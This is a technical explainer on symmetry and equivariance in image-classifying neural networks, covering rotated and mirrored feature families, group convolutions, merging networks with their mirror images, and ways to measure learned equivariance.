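Hue is the simplest case because changing a hue does not move anything in the image. Between two layers of colour centre-surround units, a unit excites the unit with the same hue in the next layer and tends to inhibit units with slightly different hues. Units with very different hues inhibit one another in early layers, but the weights between them are close to zero by later layers. Olah and colleagues suggest that the network has already separated those colours. They chose units with especially simple weights for the illustration. Other units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated connections.

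An early curve detector connects to a later one with the same orientation through a 5×5 kernel whose positive weights lie along a curve. At each point on this curve, a smaller curve running along it excites the later unit. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit at the same points. When the early and later detectors have similar but not identical orientations, the weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve where the two align better.

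In the circuit from colour contrast to lines, a line detector is more active if the colours on its two sides differ. Units that detect one colour above another, whatever the two colours are, excite a horizontal line detector, and units that detect a change of colour along the line inhibit it. The circuit is equivariant→equivariant for rotation and equivariant→invariant for hue. Together, these symmetries reduce the number of independent kernels by an unusually large factor. With steps of 30°, there are 72 colour contrast features and six line features, connected by 432 kernels. Under exact symmetry in both rotation and hue, only the angle between the colour boundary and the line matters, so six templates would generate all 432.

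### A worked example with four orientations

A simplified example has four early and four late curve detectors, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and ignores the spatial part of the kernels. Each early detector excites the late detector with the same orientation (+1), inhibits the one with the opposite orientation (−1), and has no effect on the other two (0).

| Late detector | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
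|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix is circulant, which means that each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. The first row determines the rest, so a 4×4 circulant matrix has only four free values, while an arbitrary 4×4 matrix has 16.

Suppose the early activations are (5, 2, 1, 0). The late sums are (4, 2, −4, −2), and the ReLU turns them into (4, 2, 0, 0), which removes the small early activation of 1 at 180°. After the image rotates by 90°, the early activations are (0, 5, 2, 1) and the late ones are (0, 4, 2, 0), which is the previous late list moved one place along. Inhibition between opposite orientations could help explain why the weak echoes in the early curve detectors are absent from mixed3b.

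In the real circuit each entry is a 5×5 kernel, so ten orientations in each layer would give 100 kernels and 2,500 weights. With exact symmetry, ten templates with 250 weights would be enough. Curves are also symmetric about their own axis, so the template for a difference of +36° should mirror the one for −36°, which would leave six distinct templates. The real family is only approximately symmetric, so these counts are idealized.

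### What the symmetry saves, and what exceptions cost

A researcher who understands the ten templates understands 100 connections. Olah and colleagues compare this to reverse engineering a computer program in which the compiler has pasted the same function into many places. Someone who recognizes the copies has to work out the function only once. Convolution already removes much more repetition of this kind, because a convolutional network has one channel for a feature at all positions, whereas people who study biological vision have to deal with tens of thousands of copies.

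*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a compact description of the curve circuit was enough to rebuild it. The researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the main ideas they had found in the trained network, InceptionV1. The artificial network's curve units responded to artificial curves much as InceptionV1's did, over a range of radii and orientations. This supports the description more strongly than a picture of rotating weights does, because a description that left out something essential would have produced units with different responses.

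Exceptions reduce the saving. In the example with four orientations, suppose one of the 16 weights, from the early 0° detector to the late 90° detector, changes from 0 to 0.5. The output for the first image becomes (4, 4.5, 0, 0), but the output for the rotated image is still (0, 4, 2, 0), so the two lists no longer match. A researcher therefore has to check that the template applies to every member of the family, although this is much quicker than working out each one from scratch.

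Bökman and Kahl measured how much deviations from mirror symmetry affect accuracy. They took a ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, flipped all of its kernels, reordered the flipped network's channels to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the network were exactly symmetric, the two sets would be identical and averaging would change nothing. Instead, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.9 percentage points for one network and by 4.4 for another trained with a newer procedure. By comparison, averaging two separately trained ResNet50s lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

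The irregular parts of the weights thus seem somewhat useful, but far less so than the symmetric parts. Some of the loss may come from pairing the wrong channels, since the matching method also made mistakes in networks with exact, built-in symmetry.

### Building the symmetry into the layer

Engineers can also impose the equation before training starts, and some have based such designs on what trained networks learn. A fully connected network trained on images learns copies of Gabor filters, which are small striped patches, at many positions. A convolutional network does not need those copies, but its first layer still learns others at different angles and sizes. In 2011 Bergstra, Courville and Bengio therefore built a model of images from a single Gabor filter that they shifted, rotated and scaled.

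Cohen and Welling extended the approach to every layer of a network with the group convolution. In an ordinary convolution, the weight depends on the offset between two positions. In a group convolution, each channel has a value for every combination of position and rotation, and the weight depends on the transformation that leads from one combination to the other:

out(g) = Σ_k Σ_h in_k(h) · ψ_k(g⁻¹h)

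Here g and h range over all members of the group, k ranges over the input channels, and ψ is the learned filter. Applying a transformation u to both g and h leaves the weight unchanged, because (ug)⁻¹(uh) = g⁻¹u⁻¹uh = g⁻¹h. This is the earlier equation W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)). The circulant matrix above is a group convolution for four rotations without the spatial part. Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, reports a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has this kind of convolutional structure.

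The software stores one filter for each family, generates the rotated versions, and passes them all to an ordinary convolution routine. An ordinary 3×3 layer with 20 input and 20 output channels has 3,600 weights. Cohen and Welling replaced such layers with ones that had 40 input and 40 output channels, each set made up of ten families of four rotations. A layer of that size would normally need 14,400 weights, but sharing reduced the number to 3,600.

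Built-in rotations and reflections also helped with photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a 44-layer network that had them made errors on 6.46% of images, compared with 9.45% for an ordinary network with almost the same number of weights. When training also included shifted and mirrored images, the error rates were 4.94% and 5.61%. Objects in CIFAR-10 are usually upright, so the benefit did not depend on whole images appearing at every angle.

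Enforcing rotation equivariance in every layer can still make a network less accurate. On upright handwritten digits, Weiler and Cesa found an error rate of 1.68% for a network equivariant to 16 rotations and their reflections in every layer, compared with 0.82% for a network with no such symmetry. Dropping the symmetry near the end of the network reduced the error rate to 0.68%. InceptionV1 learns a similar arrangement without having it built in, since its rotated families are mostly in the early layers.

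Symmetry built into a network can also be inexact. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) found that changing the input width by one pixel could be enough to make common architectures only approximately equivariant, even for 90° rotations, which fit the pixel grid. These approximately equivariant networks generalized significantly worse to rotations and reflections not seen in training.

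### A network with sixteen forced rotations

Olah and colleagues tested their interpretation of InceptionV1 by building equivariance into a second network. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, forcing half of its units into families of 16 rotated copies and making the other half invariant to rotation. In layer mixed3b they found analogues of four InceptionV1 families: curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors and detectors for fur parting in a particular direction. They call this a successful, non-trivial prediction and a useful check on qualitative research, in which people can easily fool themselves.

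The architecture guaranteed the rotated copies, so they are not evidence, but training determined the content of each template. If the units that researchers had grouped as "oriented fur" in InceptionV1 were unrelated features that happened to look alike, there would be no particular reason for a single template in another network to take on that role. The result therefore supports grouping those units into families.

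The match is more surprising for some features than for others. Olah and colleagues had already found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. The invariant half of the new model could not represent the angle of a curve, so any angle-specific curve detectors had to appear in the other half, and finding them there adds little. Divots and parted fur are less obvious features, so their reappearance is more informative.

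The comparison relies on feature visualizations that look alike. For curve detectors in InceptionV1, the same group had gathered seven kinds of evidence, from tuning curves to the weights. They don't report such tests for the matched families in the new model, how many families failed to match, or which features they expected before training. Someone choosing the best matches from a large set of pictures could find a few convincing pairs even if most of the features differed.

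Olah and colleagues call the model's accuracy on test images "abysmal" and attribute it to having made no effort to tune the model. The design may also have contributed, because it kept rotation symmetry where a network for upright photographs probably benefits from dropping it. On a controlled task, *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) found that imposing the wrong symmetry group was worse than imposing none. The features formed despite the poor accuracy, which suggests that they do not require a well-performing classifier. But they may not have done the same job as in InceptionV1. Comparing the weights into and out of the matched families would test this directly, though Olah and colleagues report only the features.

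## Why training produces mirrored and rotated copies

Nothing in an ordinary convolutional layer ties one filter to the mirror image of another, so the copies in a network like InceptionV1 must come from training. Bökman and Kahl's argument for why they appear depends on what the ReLU permits, the symmetry of the training images, and how similar separately trained networks are. They focused on left-right flips, which rarely change the class of a photograph.

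### What the ReLU permits

Suppose that flipping the image acts on a layer's channels through a matrix A before the ReLU and a matrix B after it. The ReLU step is then equivariant only if

ReLU(Ax) = B · ReLU(x) for every x

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, studied which matrices satisfy equations of this kind. For ReLU and invertible matrices, they found that A must equal B, which leaves only reorderings and positive rescalings of the channels. Bökman and Kahl give a short proof:

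- Let x be −1 in one channel and 0 elsewhere. ReLU(x) is then zero, so the left side must be zero too, which means that the matching column of A has no negative entries.
- Let x be +1 in that channel instead. The ReLU now changes nothing on either side, so A = B.
- Suppose a row of A has positive entries p and q in two different columns. Let x be q in the first of those channels and −p in the second. On the left the row gives pq − qp = 0. On the right the ReLU has already removed the −p, so the row gives pq, which is positive. The two sides disagree, so no row can have two positive entries.

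A ReLU layer can only use copies of channels, but a different activation function should allow other kinds of copy. For example, tanh satisfies tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so a tanh network could also use copies with the sign reversed. Shahverdi and colleagues found such copies when they trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for not respecting left-right flips. Many first-layer filters in the tanh networks had a mirrored partner, and others had a partner that was both mirrored and negated.

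ReLU and its smooth relative GELU both satisfy σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so if two channels have opposite filters, the next linear layer can recover the original signal by subtracting one from the other. A network can therefore be symmetric across two layers without having mirrored copies in between, and the lemma applies only if each layer is equivariant by itself. This effect appeared in the same experiments, where Shahverdi and colleagues measured how well a linear map could predict a layer's response to a flipped image from its response to the original. In the GELU classifier, the typical error was 19% after the first non-linearity and 6% after the next linear layer.

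### A mirrored training run

Start a network from random weights, and start a second one from the same weights with every filter flipped left to right. Train the first on a sequence of images and the second on the mirror images in the same order. A flipped filter applied to a flipped image gives a flipped activation map, so at every step the two networks make the same errors and their weight updates are mirror images. At the end, the second network is still an exact flipped copy of the first. (Layers with a stride of 2 can disturb this slightly.)

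If a mirrored photograph is as likely as the original, a training run and its mirrored version are equally likely. Engineers usually make the two photographs equally likely by flipping training images at random, which is a form of data augmentation.

So far, the argument establishes symmetry only across the whole population of possible networks. If each network has an equally likely mirrored twin, the average prediction over all of them must treat an image and its mirror image alike. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves a result of this kind for infinitely wide networks trained with full augmentation, at every training step and for any input. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that infinite width is unnecessary. But the average could be symmetric even if half of the networks detected only left-facing dogs and the other half only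 right-facing ones. Any conclusion about a single network also requires a reason to think that different training runs learn much the same features.

### The permutation conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that two sufficiently wide networks usually learn the same features but store them in a different order. The order can differ because reordering a layer's channels does not change what the network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. If the conjecture is right, averaging the weights of two trained networks after a suitable reordering should give a third that performs about as well as they do.

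The best-known support comes from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), the first work to merge two independently trained ResNets with no increase in loss along the straight line between their weights. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), reordering neurons was enough on CIFAR-10 only when a ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width or a VGG-16 was four times its normal width.

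At normal widths the resemblance is looser. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, report that even the best matching typically gives paired channels a correlation of only about 0.4. Averaging two such channels leaves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of the original variance. This loss of variance builds up from layer to layer, until the outputs of the last layers barely vary with the image. Their remedy, also called REPAIR, rescales each channel of the merged network to restore its usual mean and spread. For two ResNet50s trained separately on ImageNet, this reduced the accuracy lost by merging from 76 percentage points to 20.

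A successful merge does not always mean that the channels matched. Ito and colleagues averaged very wide networks without reordering their channels and lost only 1.3 points of accuracy for a VGG-11 and 2.7 for a ResNet-20. Reordering the channels first made the losses larger. This mainly weakens evidence from very wide networks, because two unaligned networks of normal width usually merge badly.

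*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the conjecture as empirically supported in many settings. It also points out that networks have approximate symmetries besides reordering channels. Some changes to the weights barely affect the output on the data a network receives but alter it considerably on other inputs. Two networks can therefore be nearly equivalent on that data without having the same set of channels.

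### The constraint on the kernels

Bökman and Kahl apply the permutation conjecture to a network and its mirrored twin. Both are equally likely results of training, so reordering the channels of one should approximately produce the other. The twin's kernels are the original ones flipped, which gives

τ(ψ) ≈ P₁ψP₀ᵀ

Here ψ is the array of all the layer's weights, τ flips every kernel left to right, P₀ reorders the input channels and P₁ reorders the output channels. With an equals sign, this is the kernel constraint for flips, which is the equation W = Q W P⁻¹ with the flip of each kernel written separately.

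For a small example, take a layer with one input channel, three output channels and kernels that are three positions wide and one high.

| Output channel | Kernel | Kernel after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3) |
| B | (0, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 0) |
| C | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

Flipping the kernels has the same effect as swapping A with B and leaving C in place. P₁ is that swap, P₀ is 1, and the constraint holds exactly. A and B are a mirrored pair, and C is symmetric. If the last weight of B were 2 instead of 3, the layer would contain no flipped version of A, and the constraint would hold only approximately.

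In the next layer, the swap of A and B takes the role of P₀. An output channel that P₁ leaves in place must have kernels from A and B that mirror each other, such as (5, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 5), and a symmetric kernel from C, such as (1, 4, 1). The InceptionV1 units that detect dog heads facing either way are wired roughly like this.

Flipping twice restores the original, so applying P₀ or P₁ twice should also change nothing. Bökman and Kahl assume this, but note that it can fail in practice when a layer has several nearly identical filters. They conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on mirror-symmetric data end up close to networks with group convolutions for flips.

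The same reasoning also works for rotations by 90°, but only if rotated photographs are as likely as upright ones. ImageNet does not meet that condition, so the argument does not directly explain the ten curve detectors. Small patches of a photograph come much closer to meeting it, because edges and curves occur at every angle. Units in early layers respond only to small patches, so a similar explanation is plausible for the rotated families. This is not a proof, because the errors that shape the early weights come from classifying whole, upright images, and a training run with rotated patches might not be equally likely.

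### Symmetric networks without symmetric layers

A network can be equivariant as a whole even if its layers are not, as in Bökman and Kahl's two-input example, whose output is always zero. Its first layer is W₁ = (1 0) and its second is W₂ = 0. For the first layer to be equivariant, some number c would have to satisfy c · (1 0) = (0 1), and none does. Changing W₁ to (0 0) makes the layer equivariant and leaves the output unchanged. The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues guarantees that such a change exists for a large class of networks. This guarantee has not been proved for deep ReLU networks in general, and the theorem does not explain how training would arrive at equivariant layers.

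A lack of channels is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has to compute |x|, which is the same for x and −x. With only one channel, a symmetric first layer must have a weight of zero, so the network can output only zero. The asymmetric network ReLU(x) is correct for every positive x, so it has half the average error of the symmetric one. A network with two hidden units can compute |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and those two units are a mirrored pair.

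Some features also need only one detector. For example, the texture of an elephant's skin usually appears in several orientations within the same photograph. A detector for one orientation will therefore find it in both the photograph and its mirror image, and the network can use the spare channel for another texture. Bökman and Kahl consider this realistic, because image classifiers often rely heavily on texture. Such a network would be invariant on real photographs of elephants but not on every possible image, and it would lack some of the copies that the kernel constraint requires. Curves, by contrast, need detectors for several orientations, because later layers use the angle of each curve to detect a circle.

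### Merging a network with its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl tested the prediction by merging trained networks with their flipped copies, as in the ResNet50 experiment. They paired the channels whose activations were most similar over the training images, and applied REPAIR after averaging the weights. They measured the cost with a quantity called the barrier:

barrier = (½(a₁ + a₂) − a_mid) / ½(a₁ + a₂)

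Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the two networks, and a_mid is the accuracy of the merged one. For example, one ResNet50 scored 80.3% both before and after flipping, and the merged network scored 75.9%, so the barrier was (80.3 − 75.9)/80.3, or about 0.055.

The main experiment used 18 to 24 networks of each type, trained on CIFAR-10 with the 11-layer convolutional architecture VGG11. The invariance error in the table is the relative change in a network's output caused by flipping the image.

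| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier with own mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 0.050 |
| Flipped images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 0.040 |
| Flipped images, invariance loss after the first fifth of training | 90.2% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Flipped images, invariance loss throughout | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Flip symmetry built into every layer | 89.9% | almost 0 | 0.001 |

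The invariance loss penalizes any difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. It does not directly constrain the hidden layers, yet it lowered the barrier nearly to that of the network with built-in symmetry. In the network that Bökman and Kahl illustrate, almost every first-layer filter was either symmetric or closely matched the mirror image of another filter. This is good evidence that a VGG11 trained to be invariant to flips becomes symmetric layer by layer, even though the counterexamples show that invariant networks need not.

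The built-in version should have had a barrier of exactly zero. Its barrier was 0.001 because some channels were paired incorrectly. Most of these mistakes occurred because many filters were entirely zero and so impossible to tell apart.

Pairing every channel with a mirrored twin is somewhat wasteful. The network with built-in symmetry needed half as many independent weights (4.6 million instead of 9.2 million), but its first layer had to include redundant second copies of some filters, such as a plain green one. The unconstrained networks seemed to learn a mixture of symmetric filters and mirrored pairs. The most accurate networks in the study (91.5%) had built-in symmetry only in the first two layers and used the invariance loss for the later part of training.

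The ResNet50s on ImageNet lost only 2.9 and 4.4 points in this test, against 20 for the separately trained pair of Jordan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was much smaller, with a barrier of 0.040 against 0.051 for two separate VGG11s. The permutation conjecture does not predict any advantage, since under it the mirrored twin is no different from any other network. A likely explanation is that separate training runs learn somewhat different features, while a single network contains mirrored copies of the features it has learned.

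The theory fits self-supervised networks less well. These learn without labels, by giving similar descriptions to altered versions of the same image, including flipped ones. Bökman and Kahl tested ResNet50s trained with four such methods and found barriers between 0.08 and 0.17, equivalent to losses of about 6 to 12 points. A supervised ResNet50 trained with the invariance loss had a barrier of only 0.005. Three of the four self-supervised networks had a lower invariance error than either of the standard supervised networks, so they were less sensitive to flips but harder to merge with their mirror images. They may achieve invariance through less symmetric layers, or the channel matching may work less well on them, but the experiment does not show which.

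### How much the flipped images contribute

Training on flipped images reduced the average barrier for VGG11 only from 0.050 to 0.040, and individual networks varied by about 0.005 around each average. One explanation is that the dataset is already nearly mirror-symmetric. Cars and dogs face left about as often as right in ordinary photographs, so flipping them adds little.

The comparison with separate networks is consistent with this. The mirrored twin of a network trained without flipped images is a network trained on mirrored photographs. If mirrored photographs were statistically much like the originals, the barrier to merging with that twin should be about the same as the barrier to merging with any other network. The two barriers were 0.050 and 0.051, although the comparison is imperfect because the second figure comes from networks that did see flipped images. But these barriers are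 not evidence that the network trained without flips contains extra mirrored copies of its own features. Training with flipped images also reduced the invariance error by about a third, from 0.41 to 0.28, so the flipped images affected the output more than one would expect from the barrier.

Photographs are not perfectly symmetric under reflection. *Visual Chirality* (2020) examined how reflection changes the statistics of images and found that text, the side of a shirt that has the buttons, and the way people handle objects can reveal that an image has been mirrored. Without augmentation, then, the assumption that mirrored images are equally likely is at best a good approximation.

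### Orientations missing from the training data

The argument from mirrored training runs assumes that the data contain every pattern in both orientations. Even if a class is missing some orientations, a network might learn about rotation from other classes and apply it to that one. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this with handwritten digits. They rotated every digit to eight angles and trained networks on all the images except the upright ones of one class, such as the fives.

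The networks tested were a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine them). All three did well on new images of the kinds in their training data, but considerably worse on the missing upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Sampling more angles improved the results gradually, with no point at which a network suddenly seemed to have learned rotation in general.

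To explain this, Perin and Deny used a theory in which an infinitely wide network predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. The architecture determines the measure of similarity, called the kernel (a different meaning from a window of weights). Take two digits, each at N angles, with labels +1 and −1, and list the images so that the two digits alternate. If the table of similarities is circulant, the error on one missing image is

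ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

The λ are the eigenvalues of the table, λ_N is the eigenvalue for the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, and the angle brackets denote an average over all the eigenvalues. The class is still correct when the error is below 1.

With two angles per digit, let s be the similarity between the two images of the same digit and d the similarity between images of different digits. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The eigenvalues are then 1 + s + 2d, 1 − s (twice) and 1 + s − 2d, and the last is λ_N. The values of s and d below are made up.

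| Case | s | d | Error | Prediction for a missing +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digits look different | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| The digits look alike | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |

In the second case the network assigns the missing image to the wrong digit, even though its training data included the other digit at both angles. The network classifies the missing image correctly when that image resembles the remaining images of its own class more than those of the other class. More angles help because each image then has closer neighbours. Whenever the network succeeds, it does so through this resemblance, without using the rule that rotation preserves the class.

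A network's architecture can supply the symmetry rule instead. Perin and Deny show that for a convolutional network with global average pooling, all shifted versions of an image (with wrap-around at the edges) are equally similar to one another, so the error for a shift missing from the training data is exactly zero. Their theory doesn't guarantee this for rotations, but the pooled network also made very small errors on missing rotations, perhaps because rotated digits share many local details.

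The theory assumes that the measure of similarity stays fixed during training, but real networks change it as they learn features. Perin and Deny found that ordinary networks of finite width behaved much as predicted on rotated digits, though they do not rule out that feature learning could extend a symmetry in other settings. If their result carries over to InceptionV1, its left-facing and right-facing dog detectors each had to be learned from photographs of dogs facing that way.

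## How equivariant trained networks are when measured

The kernel constraint predicts that every channel in a network either is symmetric or has a mirrored twin. Most measurements of equivariance test something less specific, such as whether the output changes with the image or whether one rule predicts the response of a whole layer. A network can do well on one test and badly on another, which explains several results that seem to conflict.

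### Output, layer and channel

A layer can be exactly equivariant to flips even if its channels have no mirrored twins. For example, a layer might have a single channel with the filter (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right. The channel has no mirrored twin because the layer lacks the filter (1, 0, −1). Flipping the image flips the activation map and multiplies every value by −1. Because this holds for every image, the layer is exactly equivariant. If the network's output is the average of the squared activations, the output is exactly invariant.

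A network that decides whether an arrow points left or right may also have a mirror-image twin for every channel, even though it has to change its answer when the image is flipped horizontally.

Trained networks also show such differences. For example, three of the self-supervised networks that Bökman and Kahl tested were less sensitive to flips than the standard supervised ones but harder to merge with their own mirror images.

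### Fitting one map to a whole layer

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a matrix A and a list of constants b such that

φ(g·x) ≈ A · φ(x) + b

Here φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, and the same A and b must work for every image. Requiring a linear map keeps the test from being trivial, as in Cohen and Welling's definition. Lenc and Vedaldi also chose linear maps because the next layer of a convolutional network applies linear filters.

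They estimated the map by minimizing

λ · R(A) + (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(φ(g·x_i), A · φ(x_i) + b)

where ℓ measures the mismatch, R penalizes complicated matrices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because A has an entry for every pair of activations. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on HOG, a hand-designed description of an image that records edge directions in small cells. Even a 5×5 array of cells required about a million parameters, and with 1,000 training images an unpenalized fit did badly on new ones. Allowing only a few non-zero entries in each row worked much better, so the true map was close to a reordering.

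For convolutional networks they used a smaller map that moves each activation to its new position and then mixes nearby positions and channels. They could train this map to make the rest of the network classify the transformed images correctly, rather than to match every activation. They concluded that most layers respond to flips, rotations and similar changes in a predictable, linear way, and that invariance increases with depth. A map trained for classification can ignore any activations that the classifier ignores, so it is weaker evidence about the layer itself than a map trained to match activations. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the method handles only affine transformations, needs a separate optimization and is hard to interpret.

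In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) shows that a linear layer is equivariant to a transformation exactly when any two inputs that give the same output still give the same output as each other after both are transformed. Suppose a layer receives two numbers (u, v) and outputs only u. If the transformation doubles u, the output also doubles, so losing v does no harm. If the transformation swaps u and v, the new output is v, and no map can compute it from u alone.

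Sun also found that a score for the fitted map can mislead. For a change of hue, a random orthogonal matrix could score higher than a correctly fitted one while ruining the network's later behaviour. An orderly response also doesn't require training. On one measure of how regularly activations change with hue, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868.

### Searching for transformed twins

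A score for individual channels comes from Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, who wanted to replace the laborious inspection that Olah and colleagues had done by hand. For channel c and transformation g, the score is

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr( f(g·x)_c , g·f(x)_c′ )

The first map is channel c's response to the transformed image. The second is channel c′'s response to the original image, with the transformation then applied to that response. If c′ is an exact twin of c, the maps match and the score is 1. The layer's score is the average over its channels, so it measures the quality of the best matches, not the number of twins. Several channels can share one best match, and accidental matches become more likely as a layer gets wider.

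The function corr is the Pearson correlation, which, unlike the more common cosine similarity, ignores the average level of each map. For example, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding 5 to every value raises it to 0.98, while the Pearson correlation stays at −1. In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, scores based on cosine similarity tended to rise with the size of the activations (a correlation of 0.63), while scores based on Pearson correlation mostly did not (0.11).

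Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on three versions of a handwritten digit dataset, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because of their rotational similarities. The first version had upright digits, the second had digits rotated by multiples of 90°, and the third also required the network to name the rotation. The three networks had similar equivariance scores until the late layers. In the early and middle layers, channels matched rotated versions of other channels much better than they matched rotated versions of themselves.

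This agrees with the rotated families in InceptionV1. It also fits the explanation that small patches supply the rotations, since the strokes of upright digits already run at many angles. A comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the score comes from training.

For translation, each channel's best match was generally itself, so the networks did not use separate channels for separate shifts. Training on randomly cropped images raised the scores from the middle layers onward, while training on flipped images had no significant effect on them. Bruintjes and colleagues also trained WideResNet-40s with one, two, four and eight times the basic number of channels. The wider networks had lower scores in their intermediate layers, even though chance matches would raise the scores of wider networks, but the final layers were about equally invariant at every width. The lower intermediate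 scores support the idea that a network with few channels has to use them efficiently.

Bruintjes and colleagues then compared six ImageNet models: four convolutional networks, plus a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which both divide the image into patches. In the early and middle layers, the convolutional networks scored higher than the other two for both translation and rotation. For rotation, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 had the highest scores in the intermediate layers but the lowest in the final layer, while the vision transformer and two EfficientNets did the opposite.

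Models with higher translation scores in the early and middle layers tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, and ranking the models by final-layer translation score gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Rotation scores before pooling had little relation to accuracy. With only six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and the models also differ in much more than equivariance.

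### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 image classifiers by measuring their response to extremely small transformations. Let g_t be a transformation of size t, such as a shift by t pixels. The Lie derivative is

L f(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t·x) ] at t = 0

To compute the derivative L f(x), one transforms the image slightly, runs the network, undoes the transformation on the output and takes the rate of change. This rate is zero for an exactly equivariant network. Class scores have no position or angle to undo, so the derivative measures their invariance. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖L f(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. For example, if a shift of 0.01 pixels changes two class scores by 0.02 and −0.01, the derivative is (2, −1) and the error for that image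 is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

More accurate models had lower equivariance errors for translation, rotation and shearing. Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers or Mixers of the same accuracy. After training, some transformers were more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks. The trend was similar for shifts of up to 10 pixels.

This is consistent with the six-model comparison because Bruintjes and colleagues found better-matched channels in the intermediate layers of convolutional networks, while Gruver and colleagues mainly compared outputs. The two studies' results on size can also both hold. Gruver and colleagues found lower output errors in larger models of the same family, and the wide networks of Bruintjes and colleagues scored worse only before the final layers.

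The correlation with accuracy does not show that equivariance makes a model accurate. An improved training procedure greatly reduced the equivariance error of a ResNeXt-50, even though it relied heavily on blending training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts. More accurate classifiers may just be more stable in general.

Learned equivariance was also weaker on unfamiliar data. Equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. However, a pretrained transformer trained further on rotated handwritten digits reached a classification error of 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six designs with built-in rotational symmetry.

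### Aliasing

The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so the error of a whole network is a sum with one term for each layer:

L(network) = Σ_i J_i · L f_i

L f_i is the error that layer i introduces, and J_i describes how the later layers amplify or reduce it. In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the translation error to downsampling and non-linearities. In transformers and Mixers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most.

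They attribute most of these errors to aliasing. A grid with N samples can represent waves with at most N/2 cycles, and a wave with more cycles appears on the grid as one with fewer. For example, a wave with seven cycles across the image, sampled at eight points, gives the same samples as a wave with one cycle and the opposite sign. If the original moves right by 1% of the image's width, the sampled wave moves left by 7%.

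Gruver and colleagues prove that the squared error from a wave with n cycles is proportional to (Alias(n) − n)², where Alias(n) is its apparent frequency. In the example, n is 7 and Alias(n) is −1, so this factor is 64. The minus sign indicates the reversed direction.

Halving the width of a map causes aliasing because the smaller grid cannot represent the finest patterns in the larger one. A ReLU also causes aliasing, because cutting off the negative half of a smooth wave creates sharp corners, which contain frequencies too high for the grid. The ReLU is still equivariant to shifts by whole positions, but not to a shift by half a position.

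BlurPool, a layer that blurs a map before downsampling it, reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training often reduced it more.

### A difference of one pixel

Downsampling can also break symmetries that fit the grid exactly, such as flips. Taking the maximum over pairs of neighbouring values in (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), moving two places each time, gives (2, 4) and leaves out the 5. The flipped list (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) gives (5, 3) and leaves out the 1, but equivariance requires (4, 2). With four values, none is left out and the problem disappears.

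Edixhoven and colleagues prove that a layer is exactly equivariant to 90° rotations only if

(i − k) mod s = 0

where i is the width of the input including padding, k is the width of the kernel and s is the stride. A 7×7 kernel with stride 2, applied to a 224-pixel image with three pixels of padding on each side, fails the condition because 230 − 7 = 223 is odd.

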